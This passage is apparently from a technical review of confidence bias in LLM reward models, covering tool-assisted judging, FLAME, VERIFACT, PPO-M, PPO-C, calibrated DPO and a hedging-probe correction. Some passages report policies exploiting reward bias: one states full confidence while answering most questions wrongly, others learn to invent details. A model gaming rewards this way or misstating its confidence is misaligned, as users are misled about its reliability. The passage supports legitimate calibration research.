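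Their coding experiment comes closer to such a test. It paired correct reference solutions to hard problems with incorrect programs by GPT-4, and judges without tools chose the correct program only 26 to 42 percent of the time. The researchers suspect the judges favored text that resembles a model's own writing. Running the code raised the accuracy of the judge with the ArenaHard prompt from 38 to 72 percent. An outside check can therefore overcome a preference for surface features, at least when its result is clear.

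Tools don't always help. The ArenaHard judge did better without them on a set of hard arithmetic problems, though tools raised its score from 88 to 93 percent on another mathematics test. On easy coding tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97 percent of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without instructions for each step brought no notable gain. The researchers also examined 30 failures on tasks the tools were not designed for, and in 9 of them the system used the wrong tool. Sometimes it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have preferred a refusal.

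### People with search, models or expertise

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human annotators had the same kinds of tools. They had to use a search engine for any task that involved fact-checking, and they checked code by having a language model run it. They could consult other models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had to make the final judgment themselves. For objective questions, models first marked each response correct or incorrect to save time, and an annotator then read the response.

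The researchers tested what the tools contributed by having the same annotators label three similar batches of data under different conditions. They then trained a reward model on each batch and averaged each model's scores over several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 |
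| The full protocol, with search and other models | 74.2 |

The batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain could be noise. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be noise. But the protocol combined search with language models, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The Skywork researchers also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels. On objective questions, people without tools matched 81 percent of the labels and language models alone matched 75 percent. The two together matched 87 percent, or 93 percent when the models also saw similar examples with verified labels. These figures measure agreement with the verified labels, not accuracy. People used search and models to produce those labels, so a method that works the same way will tend to match them even when the labels are wrong.

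The protocol could also introduce confidence bias, because an annotator who sees a model's firm verdict of "correct" may trust it just as other raters trust a firm answer. The ban on relying fully on models addresses this risk, but only if annotators follow it when they are in a hurry.

Some evidence suggests that the finished reward models depend less on style. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard cases in which the wrong response has the more attractive style. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 chose correctly in 86.5 percent of them, compared with 49.3 percent for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The new model also had far more training data, so checking can't account for all of the improvement. The test also covers style in general and doesn't isolate the effect of hedges.

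Raters with expert knowledge can also need help. The programmers in the Wen experiment all had experience with Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions, but they misjudged almost half of the trained model's programs. Their verdicts also correlated more closely with one another (0.63) than with the truth (0.49), which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes. Taking a majority vote or filtering for agreement would not remove such mistakes.

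Experts also cost much more. The Skywork team estimates that each of its annotated pairs cost $0.10 to $0.70, and annotators spent at most five minutes on each. At $0.50 each, 100,000 pairs would cost $50,000. Wen and colleagues paid student raters $4 for a correct verdict on one program when the rater was 75 percent confident. At that rate, judging both programs in 100,000 pairs would cost $800,000, and senior engineers or doctors would cost more than students.

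The Skywork researchers found some pairs that only a domain expert could judge. They considered language models with tools the only practical choice unless a developer pays for expert annotation. A cheaper compromise would be to send experts only the claims that a search leaves undecided, since a search is enough to check a claim about, for example, the capital of Tanzania.

### Training a policy on checked claims

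Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train a policy without any human ratings of factual accuracy. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 70B. The model first separated requests that called for a factual answer, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that did not, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. It then wrote four responses to each factual request. A checker split each response into facts, compared them with retrieved text and calculated the share that were correct. The responses with the highest and lowest shares became the preferred and rejected responses, unless they differed too much in helpfulness. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization to these pairs along with ordinary pairs chosen for helpfulness.

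The researchers measured accuracy with FactScore, the percentage of facts in a response that are correct, on biographies of 183 people. To measure helpfulness, they had a version of GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to a range of requests with the answers of the policy that had standard training.

| Initial fine-tuning | Preference pairs | FactScore | Correct / false facts per biography | Helpfulness win rate |
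|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard | Factuality | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Standard | Both | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware | Both | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs alone made the policy more accurate but clearly less helpful. It made fewer false claims partly because it made fewer claims overall. Using both kinds of pairs restored helpfulness and kept part of the gain in accuracy. The full method, in the last row, improved FactScore by 5.6 points over standard training with no measured loss of helpfulness.

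The checked pairs account for less than half of that improvement. Adding them raised the score by 2.6 points after standard fine-tuning and by 1.6 points after factuality-aware fine-tuning. The rest came from changing the fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues replaced human answers to factual requests with the original model's own answers.

They made this change because of a pilot study with a smaller model. The model wrote more accurate biographies when it could consult retrieved documents, with a FactScore of 55.4 against 39.1 without them. Training it to prefer the biographies written with retrieval lowered its score to 23.5. The score rose to 41.6 when the preferred examples were instead the more accurate of the model's own unaided biographies. Lin and colleagues think the first approach failed because the retrieved facts were new to the model, so the training taught it to make claims it had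 no basis for.

A correct label can still make overconfidence worse. If the preferred answer contains facts that are unavailable to the policy, the policy may learn to write with the same specificity and invent the details. Comparing answers that the policy produced without help reduces this risk.

More than half of the facts in the final policy's biographies were still false. The training checker and FactScore both split a text and consult retrieved sources, so some of the gain may reflect errors they share. The researchers noticed that the policy wrote less about obscure people, whose details it had probably not learned. Leaving out a doubtful claim prevents an error, but the reader then sees neither the claim nor the model's confidence in it.

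### Where checking falls short

Such checkers depend on splitting responses into claims, and later work found errors in this step. For VERIFACT, Liu and colleagues had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE, a widely used checker, had extracted from model responses. About 13 percent were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. For example, one response said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition about demand. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 claims per response, such as a statement that one event caused another.

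Losing a claim's conditions matters especially for confidence bias, because it can make a careful answer lose to one with fewer qualifications. If a writer adds "if demand disappears" and that condition is dropped, the checker tests a bolder claim than the writer made. VERIFACT uses three language models to find incomplete claims and then rewrites them. This leaves 19 percent fewer incomplete claims than the best alternative, so most of the problem remains.

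Verdicts on individual claims can also be wrong. The Findeis system uses a language model to judge its search results and has no separate test of whether a web page is reliable. Small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose two answers make 25 claims each, and one of them contains a single false claim. If each verdict has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, counting supported claims will pick the better answer only about 65 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. With a 2 percent error rate, it will pick the better answer about 83 percent of the time.

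Filtering sentences before checking them can make the policy less factual. Lin and colleagues used a classifier to select the sentences that needed checking, so that a phrase such as "Of course" would not affect the score. The policy's FactScore fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the classifier made too many mistakes.

Fact checking can't settle every comparison between answers. VERIFACT's test set excludes requests such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" because no one could list all the acceptable answers. In the Skywork data, about a quarter of the pairs involved subjective preferences. Confident wording can still sway raters on these questions, and a fact checker can't prevent that.

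Even a perfect checker can't determine how sure an answer should sound. It ranks "It's Dodoma" above "It's Dar es Salaam," so a confident error no longer beats a correct answer. But it gives "It's Dodoma" and "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma" the same verdict, because both make the same claim about Tanzania's capital. Two wrong answers also tie, however sure each sounds. About half the pairs in the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' accuracy rates would be ties like these.

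A developer can discard the tied pairs, but then the policy doesn't learn from the labels when to hedge. If raters' overall preferences decide those pairs instead, hedges are penalized again. Rewarding the policy directly for each correct answer encourages guessing when a wrong answer is penalized no more than an admission of ignorance. If a policy gets a certain kind of question right half the time, it can learn to say "I think" only if the reward depends on its stated confidence as well as on the verdict.

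## Training the reward model on stated confidence

A developer can make the reward depend on stated confidence by asking the policy to end each answer with a score, such as "Confidence: 8," and rewarding a high score only when the answer is good. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to do this in reinforcement learning and a third for direct preference optimization. All three use ordinary preference data, without labels for which answers are correct.

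### The appended-confidence test

The researchers first tested how existing reward models respond to confidence scores. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They added an instruction to each prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

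The test has four modes. The first is a baseline that uses the original pairs without confidence scores. The second gives the chosen answer a low score and the rejected answer a high one. The third pairs the chosen answer with an identical copy and gives one a high score and the other a low one. The fourth does the same with the rejected answer.

ArmoRM, an open reward model built on Llama 3, favored the chosen answer in 92 percent of the original pairs. Confidence scores changed its rankings considerably, especially when the prompt included the instruction:

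| Preference | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer with a low score over rejected answer with a high score | 41% | 89% |
| High score over low score on the same chosen answer | 97% | 61% |
| High score over low score on the same rejected answer | 87% | 53% |

Some preference for high confidence scores is reasonable on chosen answers, which are usually better, but it is harder to justify on rejected answers. With the instruction in place, all fifteen reward models tested preferred high scores on rejected answers. For ten of them, the scores were enough to rank the rejected answer above the chosen one in more than half of the pairs.

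Without the instruction, none of the fifteen favored the rejected answer overall, and two slightly or clearly preferred low scores on rejected answers. The bias is therefore strongest in prompts that ask for a confidence score, which are the prompts a developer would use to train a model to give one.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain such scores. The reward models are therefore unlikely to have learned this preference from raters who compared them. The preference may carry over from confident wording, or from a general association between high numbers and quality. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

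### Fine-tuning the reward model: PPO-M

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. In PPO-M, the developer first fine-tunes a finished reward model on chosen and rejected answers with random scores attached, and then runs PPO as usual. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{\uparrow}) - r(x,y_w^{\downarrow})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_l^{\downarrow}) - r(x,y_l^{\uparrow})\big),$$

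where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the arrows mark a high or low confidence score. The first term is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second when it prefers low confidence on the rejected one.

Each term in the loss compares an answer with itself, so the loss does not train the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The model has to keep that ability from its earlier training. The reward model for Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did so, scoring the chosen answer higher in 83 percent of the original RewardBench pairs before fine-tuning and 82 percent afterwards.

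The reward model's preference for confidence changed much more. Before fine-tuning, it preferred the high confidence score on 97 percent of chosen answers and 94 percent of rejected ones. Afterwards, it did so on 64 and 38 percent. The fine-tuned model still rewards high confidence on more than a third of rejected answers, and it now rewards low confidence on more than a third of chosen ones. One likely reason is that setting the right confidence requires judging a single answer on its own, which is harder than comparing two answers to rank them.

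The loss also determines how much the reward model should reward confidence. If an answer is the chosen one with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap between its high-confidence and low-confidence rewards equals $p$. In the Tanzania example, raters chose Dar es Salaam 60 times in 100, so the reward model would learn to give "Dar es Salaam" 0.41 points more with high confidence than with low. It would give "Dodoma" 0.41 points more with low confidence than with high. The correction would therefore encourage the policy to be confident in the wrong capital, even when working as designed.

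### Adjusting the reward during training: PPO-C

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. During policy training, it removes the confidence score from an answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares the result with a running average of recent rewards. The adjusted reward is

$$\text{reward} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $r$ is the reward without the confidence score, $\bar r$ is the running average and $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that scores above average earns more with high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more with low confidence. With a running average of 0.7, the formula gives:

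| Reward without the score | Confidence 0 | Confidence 0.1 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

At zero confidence, both answers earn the running average, so the policy gains nothing from improving an answer if it states zero confidence in it. This happens because the multiplier is 2. With a larger multiplier, worse answers would earn more than better ones at zero confidence. In the experiments, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 2 cut Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 0.155 to 0.046, but scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell slightly.

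The running average moves a tenth of the way toward the average reward of each new batch. When the researchers froze it at its starting value, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225. A plausible explanation is that rewards rise during training, so most answers eventually exceed a fixed threshold and high confidence increases the reward for nearly all of them.

Some answers may fall below this average because of their topic. The pairwise preference loss depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't ensure that a reward of 1.2 on a history question means the same as 1.2 on a request for code. The average also doesn't indicate how many answers are correct, since it divides a policy's answers into better and worse whether 10 percent or 90 percent of them are right.

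Another weakness of the formula is that the adjusted reward is linear in $s$. Suppose the policy has a 70 percent chance of being right, and its reward before adjustment is 1.2 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. With the same running average of 0.7, stating 70 percent confidence earns 0.98 on average, and stating 100 percent earns 1.10. The policy does best by stating full confidence whenever its expected reward before adjustment is above the running average, and zero confidence otherwise. PPO-M also gives no clear incentive to state intermediate values, because its training examples contain no scores from 4 to 6 and its loss never compares a 7 with a 10.

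### Calibrated DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes an implicit reward from the policy's probabilities, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high for answers the policy is more likely to write than the reference model is. Calibrated DPO keeps the usual loss on the original pair and adds the PPO-M loss on the copies with confidence scores. The added loss has a weight of 1 for Llama3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-7B.

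The two copies in each added term share the same answer text, so its probability cancels. For an answer $y$,

$$r(x,y^{\uparrow}) - r(x,y^{\downarrow}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\uparrow \mid x,y)}{\pi(\downarrow \mid x,y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\uparrow \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\downarrow \mid x,y)}.$$

Only the probabilities of the high and low scores remain. The added terms therefore train the policy on which score to write after an answer, while the original term trains it on the answer itself.

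### Calibration and accuracy on six datasets

Leng and colleagues tested the policies on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, an object-counting task and professional exam questions in law, medicine, accounting and teaching. Each policy answered both directly and after explaining its reasoning step by step, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10.

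In the next two tables, each cell gives the result for ordinary PPO, then PPO-M, then PPO-C. The results for Llama3-8B were:

| Dataset | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct answers* | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.884 / 0.839 / 0.803 | 0.502 / 0.570 / 0.534 | 11.0 / 11.9 / 10.5 |
| SciQ | 0.068 / 0.027 / 0.032 | 0.651 / 0.612 / 0.589 | 91.1 / 89.8 / 90.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 / 0.121 / 0.046 | 0.582 / 0.557 / 0.584 | 76.4 / 77.1 / 77.0 |
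| TruthfulQA | 0.425 / 0.399 / 0.349 | 0.544 / 0.581 / 0.486 | 46.5 / 47.0 / 44.6 |
| Object counting | 0.508 / 0.479 / 0.441 | 0.499 / 0.523 / 0.531 | 49.1 / 50.5 / 50.9 |
| Professional exams | 0.408 / 0.385 / 0.332 | 0.494 / 0.493 / 0.526 | 50.5 / 50.2 / 48.0 |
| *Step by step* | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.257 / 0.191 / 0.155 | 0.523 / 0.550 / 0.558 | 73.9 / 77.0 / 76.4 |
| SciQ | 0.086 / 0.039 / 0.018 | 0.676 / 0.664 / 0.647 | 87.9 / 87.7 / 86.8 |
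| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 / 0.156 / 0.117 | 0.629 / 0.579 / 0.605 | 73.6 / 73.5 / 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.473 / 0.428 / 0.329 | 0.585 / 0.567 / 0.519 | 41.1 / 43.7 / 46.8 |
| Object counting | 0.365 / 0.286 / 0.253 | 0.502 / 0.534 / 0.525 | 63.4 / 70.3 / 69.6 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 / 0.433 / 0.380 | 0.561 / 0.542 / 0.597 | 46.4 / 44.2 / 43.5 |

For Mistral-7B they were:

| Dataset | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
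|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct answers* | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.868 / 0.796 / 0.816 | 0.583 / 0.506 / 0.534 | 9.7 / 10.2 / 8.5 |
| SciQ | 0.097 / 0.011 / 0.040 | 0.550 / 0.509 / 0.579 | 89.0 / 88.8 / 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 / 0.116 / 0.131 | 0.559 / 0.530 / 0.543 | 77.5 / 76.3 / 75.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.334 / 0.245 / 0.268 | 0.557 / 0.557 / 0.546 | 58.3 / 60.7 / 58.9 |
| Object counting | 0.501 / 0.425 / 0.495 | 0.500 / 0.507 / 0.524 | 49.9 / 48.3 / 48.4 |
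| Professional exams | 0.430 / 0.372 / 0.369 | 0.489 / 0.489 / 0.510 | 49.9 / 50.2 / 50.5 |
| *Step by step* | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.415 / 0.338 / 0.377 | 0.523 / 0.597 / 0.564 | 58.0 / 59.8 / 60.7 |
| SciQ | 0.113 / 0.039 / 0.085 | 0.579 / 0.658 / 0.695 | 87.7 / 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.187 / 0.116 / 0.131 | 0.624 / 0.612 / 0.637 | 77.0 / 76.7 / 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.368 / 0.314 / 0.321 | 0.591 / 0.640 / 0.611 | 55.8 / 54.1 / 55.5 |
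| Object counting | 0.460 / 0.413 / 0.434 | 0.499 / 0.550 / 0.510 | 54.0 / 56.0 / 56.3 |
| Professional exams | 0.478 / 0.409 / 0.425 | 0.528 / 0.553 / 0.559 | 47.6 / 45.8 / 47.3 |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 settings, and PPO-C did in all 24. AUROC rose in only 13 settings with PPO-M, two of them by just 0.0001, and in 16 with PPO-C. These results support Leng and colleagues' claim that both methods consistently achieve lower ECE than the alternatives, but not their claim that both consistently achieve higher AUROC.

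The two measures clearly disagree on SciQ with direct answers. PPO-M cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.068 to 0.027, but its AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.612. The average confidence came closer to the policy's accuracy of about 90 percent, but the scores became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The policy got only about 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so the fall in AUROC could be due to chance. The disagreement is larger for PPO-C on TruthfulQA with step-by-step answers, where Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.329 and its AUROC fell from 0.585 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

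The table averages the published figures over all 24 settings, weighted equally, to make the overall pattern easier to see. It includes two controls. One is PPO with the same requests for confidence scores as PPO-M but an uncorrected reward model. The other is further DPO training on the calibration pairs, without the confidence terms.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.378 | 0.560 | 56.7 |
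| PPO | 0.362 | 0.555 | 59.4 |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 0.388 | 0.533 | 59.2 |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 0.562 | 59.9 |
| PPO-C | 0.298 | 0.563 | 59.7 |
| DPO | 0.393 | 0.557 | 57.2 |
| DPO, with further training | 0.350 | 0.567 | 57.8 |
| Calibrated DPO | 0.258 | 0.618 | 57.5 |

Ordinary PPO didn't raise the average ECE, partly because it made the policies more accurate. Asking for confidence scores during training with an uncorrected reward model did raise it. On GSM8K with direct answers, the Llama3-8B policy from this control had an accuracy of 0.1046 and an ECE of 0.8954. These add up to 1, so the policy must have stated full confidence on every question, though it got nearly nine in ten wrong. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can reach the policy, at least for Llama3-8B. For Mistral-7B, the control's ECE was higher than ordinary PPO's in only half of the settings.

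PPO-M and PPO-C lowered average ECE by about 0.05 and 0.06 compared with ordinary PPO, while AUROC and accuracy barely changed. A developer could get much the same result by subtracting five or six percentage points from every confidence score. The policies were still very overconfident on hard questions. On GSM8K with direct answers, Llama3-8B's average confidence after PPO-M works out to about 96 percent, but only 12 percent of its answers were correct.

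Compared with ordinary DPO, calibrated DPO raised AUROC in all 24 settings and lowered ECE in 23. In the one exception, Mistral-7B's direct answers on SciQ, ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.097, but AUROC also rose, from 0.581 to 0.724, so a reader would probably find the confidence scores more useful. Further training on the same pairs without the confidence terms accounts for part of the average improvement in ECE but little of the improvement in AUROC. Calibrated DPO also reduced accuracy in some settings. The largest drop was on object counting, where Llama3-8B's step-by-step accuracy fell from 64.8 to 56.7 percent, compared with 62.1 percent after further training without the confidence terms.

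Using a reward model from PPO-M in PPO-C didn't improve calibration over ordinary PPO. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, the combination had an ECE of 0.177, about the same as ordinary PPO. The researchers suspect that a reward model fine-tuned on answers with confidence scores gives less suitable rewards once PPO-C removes those scores.

### When the chosen answer is wrong

All three methods use a rater's preference as a substitute for correctness. PPO-M and calibrated DPO do so directly, by training for high confidence on chosen answers, while PPO-C relies on a reward model trained on the same kind of choices.

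The substitution can fail even if raters never make a mistake. Suppose both answers to the question about Tanzania are wrong, one saying Dar es Salaam and the other Arusha. One still has to be chosen, and PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer high confidence on it. If both answers say Dodoma and one has a better explanation, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer low confidence on the other, even though that answer is also correct.

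This could be common. In the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' accuracy rates, both answers are wrong in 32 percent of pairs and both are right in 17 percent. In these pairs, even perfect raters would have to choose a wrong answer or reject a right one.

Leng and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They built their calibration data from twelve public datasets, taking about 2,500 pairs from each, and kept only pairs with a large difference in score where scores were available. They explain that in one mathematics dataset, answers with similar scores often reach the same result by different reasoning, so training for low confidence on one of them would be misleading. A large difference in score makes it less likely that the two answers are equally good, but both may still be wrong if one is much better written than the other.

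Four of the datasets had no scores, so the researchers sampled pairs from them at random. One was the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, where Movva and colleagues found that uncertain or evasive responses win less often. If some of those responses lost because of their tone, the correction would use the raters' confidence bias as evidence that the answers deserve low confidence.

PPO-C can pass on the same bias. It removes the confidence number at the end of an answer but leaves phrases such as "I'm not certain" in the text. A reward model that penalizes hedges will score such an answer lower, and if the score falls below the running average, the policy gets more reward for stating low confidence. An emphatic wrong answer can score above the average, in which case the policy gets more reward for stating high confidence.

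The instruction also asks for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of a response, which are two different things. For example, one rejected RewardBench answer describes how to detail a car by washing and polishing the outside, vacuuming the inside, and cleaning the air vents. Nothing in it is obviously false, and it may have lost because the other answer was more thorough. Low confidence would be reasonable if the score stood for helpfulness, but on the six evaluation datasets the score is treated as the probability of being correct.

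Verified labels would remove most of these problems. Since each term in the PPO-M loss compares an answer with itself, a developer could sort answers by a fact checker's verdict and train for high confidence on the correct ones and low confidence on the incorrect ones. Two wrong answers to the same question, which would tie in a ranking by correctness, could then both serve as examples for low confidence. However, someone would have to establish which answers are correct, and Leng and colleagues designed their methods to avoid this.

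### Later tests

Fein and colleagues conclude from a 2026 version of the test that overconfidence persists in current reward models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They attached "low," "medium" or "high" confidence to answers to problems with known solutions, then checked whether the level each reward model preferred matched its ability to pick the right answer. Because the solutions were known, they did not have to assume that chosen answers were correct.

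The corrections did less well when other researchers tested them. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had an ECE of 0.346 when prompted for a confidence score, compared with 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C. PPO-M had a lower AUROC than the prompted model (0.527 versus 0.586) and lower accuracy (57 percent versus 63 percent). The comparison didn't include a policy trained with ordinary PPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. But it gives developers little reason to expect PPO-M or PPO-C to beat prompting on new questions.

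The same experiment suggests that the model had much better information about its own reliability than its stated confidence showed. When the researchers measured confidence by how often its repeated answers to the same question agreed, AUROC was 0.821 and ECE was 0.113.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a reason why reinforcement learning may fail to bring this information out. Before training, the models in the study stated confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses, and mostly gave a few high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence scores that a policy produces, so a policy that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when doing so would earn a higher reward. Even with rewards based on known answers, ECE fell but AUROC did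 not improve.

This may also explain why calibrated DPO did better than PPO-M. The researchers wrote low scores into the DPO training pairs, so the policy learns from them even if it would not have produced them. The resulting policies' confidence scores were indeed more spread out, while those of PPO-M shifted only slightly lower. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the starting models also differed.

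Later methods mostly use a known answer instead of the rater's choice, and they replace the linear reward with one that is highest when the stated probability is accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that a small Qwen model trained with rewards based on the Brier score was well calibrated, while the same model trained only for correctness was overconfident.

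## Removing confidence bias from a finished reward model

Developers who use someone else's reward model may not have the data to retrain it. Fein and colleagues correct such a model without changing its weights. They find the part of the model's internal state that represents hedging and subtract it before the model computes a score.

### Subtracting a direction

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a final layer called the reward head converts the activation into a score. Fein and colleagues collected activations for pairs of answers such as "The answer is Dodoma" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Dodoma." They then took the difference between the average hedged activation $\bar h^{+}$ and the average plain one $\bar h^{-}$, and scaled it to length 1:

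$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

This vector, called a probe, points from plain wording towards hedged wording. To score a new answer with activation $h$, the correction removes the component of $h$ that lies along the probe:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for complete removal. In most current reward models the reward head is a weighted sum with some weights $w$, so the corrected reward is

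$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

If the model penalizes hedges, $w \cdot p$ is negative, and the correction adds back reward in proportion to how hedged the answer looks. At full strength, the correction gives the hedged and plain answers used to build the probe exactly the same average reward, because their average activations differ only along $p$. The rewards within a single pair can still differ.

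Fein and colleagues also specify how an unbiased reward model should rank answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an added hedge, the order is

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

In the Tanzania example, a plain "Dodoma" should rank first, then a hedged "Dodoma," then a hedged "Dar es Salaam," and a plain "Dar es Salaam" last. A fact checker's verdicts alone can't produce this order. The researchers apply the standard only to reward models that can tell right answers from wrong ones on the task.

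### What the correction did to hedged answers

The researchers tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers from four datasets, covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. They built the probes from about 500 questions in each of three datasets and 1,172 in the fourth, then tested the probes on other questions.

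Accuracy here is how often the reward model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows results before and after the correction. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Prefers hedged to plain wrong answer | Prefers plain to hedged right answer, when it ranks the plain answers correctly |
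|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% |

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty, but it also weakened a preference that the researchers want to keep. When the models could identify the right answer, they scored its plain version above its hedged version 92 percent of the time on average before the correction, but only 65 percent of the time afterwards.

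After the correction, the reward model's remaining preference for plain answers depended more on whether it got the question right. On questions it got wrong, its preference for the plain version of the right answer fell from 81 to 40 percent, and the gap between questions it got right and questions it got wrong grew from 11 points to 25. A policy trained on the corrected reward would have some incentive to hedge on questions that are hard for the reward model, even if they are easy for the policy. For example, a policy that can correctly name Tanzania's capital could still gain by hedging if the reward model gets that question wrong.

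Fein and colleagues don't report how often a hedged wrong answer scores above a plain correct one. That comparison matters after a correction that raises the relative scores of hedged answers, because a reward model could pass the other tests and still score "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Dar es Salaam" above "It's Dodoma" as an answer to "What is the capital of Tanzania?"

The probe also comes from a single phrase. Within that template, one direction captures most of the difference between hedged and plain answers. Removing that direction reduced a simple classifier's AUROC for separating the two kinds of activation from between 0.81 and 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.56. To see whether the probe responds to other hedges, the researchers looked at 257 cases in RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, where the correction changed which answer a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the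 uncertainty expressed in the newly preferred answers at 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the answers they replaced. The probe therefore has some effect on ordinary hedges, but the difference is small.

### When removal destroys information

Fein and colleagues built a separate correction for stated confidence. They made a probe for each level (low, medium and high), removed all three at different strengths, and repeated their version of the appended-confidence test. The table shows how closely each reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with its ability to pick the right answer.

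| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. The researchers report that every model improves significantly at some removal strength, but Skywork-Llama-8B's best gain is 0.003, well within its 0.009 margin of error.

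Their explanation is that a reward model with little bias rewards high confidence partly because it detects that the answer is correct. The probe then captures both this signal and the bias, so subtracting it removes both. Two imaginary reward models show how this could produce the pattern in the table. Each cell gives the extra reward for stating high confidence instead of low, first for an answer the model classifies as correct, then for one it classifies as wrong.

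| Strength | Model A: right / wrong | Model B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 / −1.5 |
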